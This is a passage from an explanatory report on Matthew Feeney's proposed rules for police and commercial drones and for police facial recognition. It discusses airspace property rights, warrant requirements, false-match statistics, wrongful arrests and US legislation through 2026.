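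Donohue would therefore give the FAA less power over low airspace than Skorup would. Lawyers at Baxenberg's firm take a third position in *The Space Between*, a paper separate from the book. They argue that federal airspace should extend down to where drones fly, just as property rights were once limited to make room for aeroplanes. In 2018 Feeney expected that drones would need federal leadership, which is hard to reconcile with Donohue's chapter.

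The disagreement is difficult for libertarians. On Skorup's view, a company that no longer needs the FAA's permission might need permission from every household under its route. Libertarians who care most about property will accept that, but those who care most about new inventions will want a federal rule that overrides the households' objections. The Supreme Court has since strengthened property owners' case in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). According to the Federalist Society's *Developments on Drones, Air Rights, and Takings*, the Court included invasions by plane among the government-authorized intrusions that count as physical takings of property, for which the government must pay.

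Property rights do not solve the surveillance problem, however. Feeney had already noted in 2016 that a right to exclude drones below 350 or 500 feet would not have stopped the police plane at 1,000 feet in *Ciraolo*. Laperruque, of the Project on Government Oversight, dealt with this in the book by proposing four rules for police:

- They must have a warrant based on probable cause.
- They must try less invasive methods first.
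- They must protect people and property outside the warrant's scope.
- They must explain how much surveillance they want and why.

The duty to try other methods first goes further than Feeney's own proposals, though he had described an Oklahoma bill with a similar condition.

### One garden, two flights

Suppose a drone with a camera flies 150 feet above a family having lunch in their fenced back garden. If it belongs to a delivery firm, Feeney's approach relies on ordinary law. The firm pays for the damage if it drops a parcel through the greenhouse roof, and Peeping-Tom laws apply if the operator stops to film a bedroom. The family can sue if the flights become a daily disturbance, but one quick flight would probably give them no claim. In an interview on the podcast TSOE, Feeney discussed the long-established law of nuisance and trespass as owners' best defence against drones. Under Skorup's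 presumption, regular flights at that height would be trespass, so the firm would have to fly along the street instead.

Now suppose that police fly the same drone over the same garden to look for marijuana. Under *Ciraolo* and *Riley*, they probably do not need a warrant unless state law requires one. Feeney would require a warrant, though police could fly without one to look for a lost child. He would also forbid them to arm the drone, and because growing marijuana is not a violent crime, they could not run face-matching software on the video. Because the flight was a search, they would keep the footage for perhaps three years even if they found nothing, and they would have to include the flight in their published figures.

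The distinction between commercial and police drones weakens if police can ask a delivery firm for its video. Feeney's deletion rule covers footage from police drones, and a law that requires a warrant before police fly a drone does not obviously apply when they request a recording from somebody else. Feeney argues that the law should restrict the government's access to company data, which is the right general approach, but his drone proposals include no specific rule for doing so. A statute could apply the same warrant requirement to footage that police buy, borrow or request.

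Courts have begun to provide part of this protection. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* that the Fourth Amendment limits police searches of phone location histories held by technology companies. A federal judge in Oklahoma relied on that decision in October to throw out evidence from licence-plate cameras (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*). Her ruling does not bind other courts, and neither case involved drone video.

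### American drone rules in 2026

Amazon no longer needs England for drone delivery, and in August 2026 it was expanding the service to nearly 500 American cities (Gunn, 2026, *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities*). But the United States still lacks the general rule that Feeney wanted. Congress told the FAA in 2024 to write one for flights beyond the operator's sight, and the agency published its proposal, Part 108, in August 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation promised a "predictable and clear pathway" for uses such as package delivery and farming.

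The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet, and operators would need an FAA permit or certificate, according to Holland & Knight (2025). They would also have to launch from access-controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* explains. This would be easier than seeking individual waivers, but companies would still need permission.

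One disputed part of the proposal would require some manned aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones. The FAA reopened public comment on it in January 2026. The final rule was still under White House review on December 3, four days before its legal deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The FAA has moved faster for the police. Many departments want to send drones to emergency calls ahead of officers, which requires a waiver. The agency granted 976 of these waivers between 2018 and April 2025, when it simplified the process. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other public safety agencies had received waivers under the new process, Beryl Lipton reported in Techdirt's *police drones*. Feeney would have wanted the FAA to put commercial drones first. His 2016 rules also leave open how to treat footage of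 the gardens a drone passes on its way to a genuine emergency.

Legislatures have taken up Feeney's warrant proposal more than any other, though he listed 12 states that already required warrants for police drones. The Cato Policy Report counted 18 in 2021. Virginia and Oregon had also banned weapons on police drones before he wrote, while Florida's definition of a police drone allowed for a lethal payload.

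Building-code inspectors in Sonoma County, California, had flown drones over homes and fenced yards without warrants. In September 2026 the county settled a lawsuit and agreed to stop, except in limited situations such as emergencies or when the owner consents, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Settles Lawsuit with Sonoma County, Curbing Invasive Runaway Drone Surveillance Program* (2026). The settlement also sets rules for keeping data and notifying residents, according to Bosch's *ACLU Settlement Curbs Code Enforcement Drone Surveillance in California* (2026). Its terms closely resemble the rules Feeney proposed, but they apply to one county's inspectors and not to the police.

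Some governments have instead restricted private drones that might watch officials. In 2014, during protests in Ferguson, Missouri, the FAA closed 37 square miles of airspace at the request of police, and the Associated Press later found that the purpose was to keep the news media out. Donohue (2025) cited this episode in *Defending Against Drones* when she warned senators about federal powers to seize or destroy drones without notice. Civil liberties groups and photographers' associations have now asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down another FAA flight restriction. Cope (2026) says in *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction That Criminalized Recording Immigration* that the restriction made it a crime to record immigration agents by drone.

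## Why did Feeney want police facial recognition restricted but not banned?

Feeney thought facial recognition could help police find missing people and violent criminals, and that strict rules could stop them from using it to watch everyone else. He set out those rules on Cato's blog on May 13, 2019, in an article titled "Should Police Facial Recognition Be Banned?" The next day San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other agencies from using the technology. In the article, which FEE reprinted as *Should Police Be Able to Use Facial Recognition Technology?* (2019), Feeney had already called a ban appropriate "given the current state of affairs" and asked which rules might make one unnecessary.

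### The five conditions

Feeney described his list as "in-progress". It had five conditions:

- Police may not use real-time facial recognition, which identifies people on live video as they pass a camera. They may use the software only as an investigative tool.
- Police databases may hold only people with outstanding warrants for violent crimes, and police need probable cause to add anyone. Families may also add missing relatives and have them promptly removed.
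- The source code and the datasets used to build the system must be open to anyone.
- Police must first inform the local community and allow ample time for public comment.
- Police must wait until they can demonstrate "at least a 95 percent identity confidence threshold" across groups that differ in sex, race, age and so on.

Feeney wrote that even if the software were perfect, people might stay away from protests and other lawful gatherings if police cameras could identify everyone there. This worried him more than errors did. A former manager of the Las Vegas police body-camera programme had already imagined walking down a street while software picked out a passer-by wanted for burglary. The database condition protects the other passers-by better than an order not to look them up would, because their faces are not stored.

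The condition on open data is harder to defend. The datasets consist of people's faces, often millions of them, so publishing them would invade privacy and help anyone who wanted to build another surveillance system.

Feeney admitted that his conditions would make police use "very rare or perhaps even nonexistent", and he accepted that outcome. He had been more permissive before the project began. In *Caution needed in the use of police body cameras* (Feeney 2016), he asked for reasonable suspicion before a search and regular purges of the databases, and called it foolish to think that police should never use the technology.

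Feeney did not call for a ban because he thought a tool could be both dangerous and useful. In *Facial recognition technology is getting out of control* (Feeney 2020), he compared facial recognition to wiretapping, which produces valuable evidence but requires a judge's order before police may use it. Yet none of the five conditions he listed for facial recognition requires a judge to approve a search.

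### What Feeney told Congress in 2021

In his written statement for a House subcommittee hearing on July 13, 2021, Feeney listed only four policies. He left out the ban on real-time use and did not explain why. He had called for that ban in March 2020 and listed it again in the Washington Examiner's *Regulate facial recognition, don't ban it* (2022), so he had not abandoned it for good. But under the four policies alone, police could use facial recognition on live camera footage to search for people on a wanted list.

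He also loosened the database rule, which now covered "violent or other serious crimes". Police could still use software trained on other people's faces, as long as they did not search those faces. He gave six months as an example of ample time for public comment.

Most of the statement's figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Twenty reported owning a facial recognition system or using someone else's, and together they employed roughly 120,000 officers. Ten had used Clearview AI, a company that copies photographs from websites and lets customers search them by face.

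Feeney wrote that the ten agencies "use" Clearview, which was a little too strong, because GAO had asked about the two years to March 2020 and some agencies had only used free trials of Clearview or a competitor. But the count may have been too low. Five agencies that denied using Clearview appear in the company's internal data, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use*.

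The agencies' systems could search billions of images, and Feeney added that the vast majority showed law-abiding people, which is hard to dispute. Clearview told GAO that it had about 3 billion photographs from the internet, and a Homeland Security database held another 836 million, including visa and passport pictures. The same person can appear in many of these images, so the systems may not cover billions of people.

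Feeney left out the finding that would have helped his case most, which is that 13 of the 14 agencies that used facial recognition in criminal investigations did not know which outside systems their own staff were using. An agency without that information could not obey a limit on databases even if it wanted to. GAO advised the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to keep track of these systems, and still lists that advice as only partially addressed.

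Feeney wanted to leave private uses alone. He hoped facial recognition would one day end ticket queues at stations, concerts and cinemas, and he expected it to help with payments and assist people with poor sight. He argued that limits on police databases would also help companies, because they could develop such services without worrying that police would search their customers' pictures.

### Why a large database produces more false matches

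The expected number of false matches in a search equals the false match rate multiplied by the number of stored faces. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that software wrongly matches a photograph to 0.1 percent of strangers' faces, and that it always finds the culprit if the culprit is stored:

| Stored faces | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right, if the culprit is stored |
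|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 |

If the culprit's photo is not in the database, every match is wrong. Detectives can start with the closest matches rather than investigate a thousand people. But the closest stranger among a million people will usually look more like the culprit than the closest among 10,000, so a detective or witness is less likely to notice that the match is wrong.

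Good software does far better than 0.1 percent on good photographs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tests systems that companies submit. In March 2026 the best one could compare mugshots with one false match in a million comparisons while missing one true match in 500, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. At that rate, a search of a million mugshots would produce about one false match. Accuracy falls with worse pictures. The best system for identifying mugshots missed about one person in 30, instead of one in 500, when it matched kiosk pictures with visa photographs, and crime-scene footage is often poorer still.

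Feeney was right to ask for results by demographic group. In March 2025 the top system made a false match about once in 15,000 comparisons for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about once in 50 for West African women over 65. At the second rate, each search of a database of 10,000 such women would produce about 200 false matches. The federation warns that figures for groups this narrow are noisy, and the chief scientist of one company put the gap between racial groups in practice at only about 1.5 times. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports very small differences for the top-ranked algorithms in NIST's latest tests. But NIST's demographic tests do not include surveillance footage, so they cannot show how large the gap is in police work.

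Feeney's 95 percent threshold is the weakest of his conditions. The software's confidence score measures how similar two faces look, not how likely they are to belong to the same person. That likelihood also depends on how many faces the software searched and whether the right one was among them. Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, was a "93% match" for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant, according to Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong*. The restaurant was more than 300 miles from Dillon's home, in a town he had never visited.

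It is also unclear whether Feeney meant his 95 percent condition as a setting in the software or a measured success rate. His article mentions an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) test in which Amazon's software, set to a threshold of 80 percent, wrongly matched 28 members of Congress. He gave Amazon's recommended setting as 95 percent, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that Amazon's documentation recommended 99 percent for police. If he meant a success rate, 95 percent would allow one wrong match in every 20. A better condition would cap the false match rate for each group, measured on the kind of photographs police have and a database of the size they search.

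### Would police obey the rules?

Supporters of a ban doubt that any rules would work. Caitlin Seeley George of the privacy group Fight for the Future said the technology "cannot be reformed or regulated" and compared it to nuclear and biological weapons, as Bailey (2021) reported in *Congress Weighs a Moratorium on Facial Recognition and Biometric Surveillance Technologies*. Many police departments already tell officers that a match is only a lead. In *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024), ACLU lawyer Wessler argues that such warnings fail because even the extra steps officers take can make the error worse. For example, officers may put the match in a photo line-up, where a witness naturally picks the person whom software chose for resembling the suspect. Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that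 such line-ups contributed to at least seven wrongful arrests.

These failures are strong evidence against rules that rely on officers' restraint, but Feeney's database rule does not rely on it. Nothing in the ACLU's accounts suggests that Dillon was wanted for anything before the software picked him out, so a database of wanted people would presumably not have included him. The rule would not protect someone who was wanted for one violent crime and wrongly matched to another. Feeney's conditions also did not bar arrests based on a match alone, and he named no penalty for departments that broke his rules.

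Bans do not always last. Virginia passed one of the strictest in the country in 2021, and its lawmakers decided to lift it the next year. Feeney wrote in the *Washington Examiner* that other places planned to reverse their bans because they feared a rise in violent crime. He blamed the reversals on a false choice between a ban and unchecked use. If he was right, narrow rules might last longer than a ban, provided they actually let police solve some serious crimes.

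### Whom could police still identify?

The greatest difficulty with Feeney's rules is that police could not identify a murderer who was not already in the database, which was also true of his 2016 rules for drone footage. Most unknown suspects would not be in it, because they have no outstanding warrant for a violent or other serious crime. Yet in 2022 Feeney named identifying suspects in violent crimes as one of the technology's beneficial uses.

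A database of wanted people is better suited to finding fugitives whose names police already know. But the most direct way to find them is to compare live camera footage against the database, which Feeney's 2019 list forbids. Together the two conditions leave police with a few uses, such as checking whether a man in an old recording is a known fugitive or identifying a lost person whose family has supplied a picture.

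One case shows a drawback of Feeney's restrictions. Jarrod Ramos, who faced five charges of first-degree murder, refused to identify himself after his arrest, so police used facial recognition to identify him. Bala and Watney (2019), in *What are the proper limits on police use of facial recognition*, thought most citizens would be comfortable with that. Feeney's database would have helped only if Ramos had already been wanted for another violent crime. New York police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of facial recognition in the first five years they used it, though that figure does not show how many of those people were guilty or how many police would have caught anyway.

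Feeney could have kept the strict database for routine searches and let a judge authorise a search of a wider one, such as driving-licence photographs, for a murder with no other leads. That would fit his wiretapping comparison better than his own list does. But it would keep millions of innocent people in what Georgetown University researchers call the "perpetual lineup", the practice he most wanted to end.

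### Clearview and the companies that collect faces

In 2020 Feeney wanted lawmakers to stop police from using Clearview's app. His database rule would have the same effect, since almost nobody in Clearview's collection is wanted for a violent crime. He pointed out that people cannot protect themselves by staying off social media, because a friend may post their picture. Clearview's defenders replied that the app had helped identify sexually abused children. Feeney acknowledged this but did not think it justified unlimited use.

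Feeney's rules did little to limit the collection of photographs. Clearview could keep copying them and selling searches to private customers, which included the department store Macy's, according to a leaked client list he cited. The company now claims to have more than 70 billion images. This gap in the rules follows from Feeney's view that companies are less dangerous than the state, but a stalker or an employer who learns a stranger's name can also do harm.

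Police can also receive the results of private searches secondhand, as in the case Yu and Wessler describe of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. A bank's investigator emailed a picture of a woman who had made fraudulent withdrawals in Maryland to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and sent back Williams's name, which the investigator passed to the police. Detectives thought the pictures looked alike and got warrants. Williams spent six months in jail, though she had never been to Maryland. A limit on the databases that police search might not have prevented this, because the police had not run the search.

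### How others received the proposal

Other think tanks responded favourably to Feeney's conditions. In a June 2019 article for Brookings, Bala and Watney called his suggestions useful. They agreed that police should use facial recognition only after the fact, and that ideally the database should contain only people with active arrest warrants. They accepted a temporary moratorium but opposed a permanent ban. They also improved on Feeney's list by suggesting that a judge or magistrate review each proposed use and that lawmakers list the offences serious enough to justify one.

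*Congressional Digest* excerpted the 2019 article as Feeney's *Facial Recognition* (2020), in an issue on the pros and cons of regulating biometric technology. The month before, Feeney moderated a Federalist Society discussion between Watney and Ashkhen Kazaryan of TechFreedom, and R Street posted the discussion as Watney's *Tech Roundup Episode 8* (2020).

Libertarians disagreed about how far to restrict facial recognition. Thierer suggested that San Francisco's ban might be a "technopanic", according to Reason's *Are We Seeing Early Signs of a Facial Recognition Technopanic?* (2019). In 2021 Bailey, Reason's science correspondent, welcomed a proposed federal moratorium as coming "not a moment too soon". Feeney's position was between theirs, though in practice his conditions would have allowed police little more use of the technology than the moratorium Bailey supported.

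### American law and wrongful arrests in 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on facial recognition, and federal agents now use it in ways that Feeney's conditions would forbid. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use a smartphone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face and search for a match. ICE does not have to let people refuse, and it keeps each photograph for 15 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). The app draws on a database of 1.2 billion images, according to Bloomberg Law's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database*. It takes photographs rather than live video, but it identifies people on the spot. Agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. Since December 2025, a federal rule has also extended facial recognition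 to all noncitizens who enter or leave the country.

More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions ban police use of facial recognition altogether. Oregon and New Hampshire forbid police to combine it with body cameras. Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for some uses, including real-time identification, which Feeney wanted to prohibit. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, the department may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar protection in state law. Feeney's list doesn't include this rule, which directly addresses the mistake behind most of the known wrongful arrests.

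Nobody seems to keep an official count of wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. The Federation of American Scientists knew of at least nine as of March 2026. The ACLU named 14 in April, and its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reported 15 by June. Most of the people arrested were Black, though Dillon is white. These counts include only cases that became public, so they don't measure how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

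Several victims are now suing. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Her complaint alleges that police treated a match as probable cause without other evidence, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). In November a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio proceed. He had been jailed over a bad cheque presented at a bank where he had not been. Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective's department had a policy that matches were only leads. This is an early ruling by a trial court, but it gives officers a reason to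 follow such policies, because they may have to pay damages if they don't.

The main proposals in Congress are closer to a ban than to Feeney's conditions. A February 2026 bill would stop ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using facial recognition and make them delete the data they have collected, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026). The Facial Recognition Act of 2025 would instead regulate the technology, with annual NIST tests of police systems for accuracy and bias.

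On September 25, 2026, Senator Edward Markey and four other Democrats reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, according to a Markey release carried by Targeted News Service. Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal had also led an earlier version, described in her office's *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023). The new bill would bar federal agencies from identifying people by face, voice or gait until Congress passed a law allowing it. It would also withhold some federal grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar moratoriums, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). Courts could not admit information collected in violation of the act, and people could sue if an agency used their biometric data unlawfully. Congress could add these last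 two remedies to Feeney's conditions without banning the technology, which would address much of the complaint that police ignore rules.
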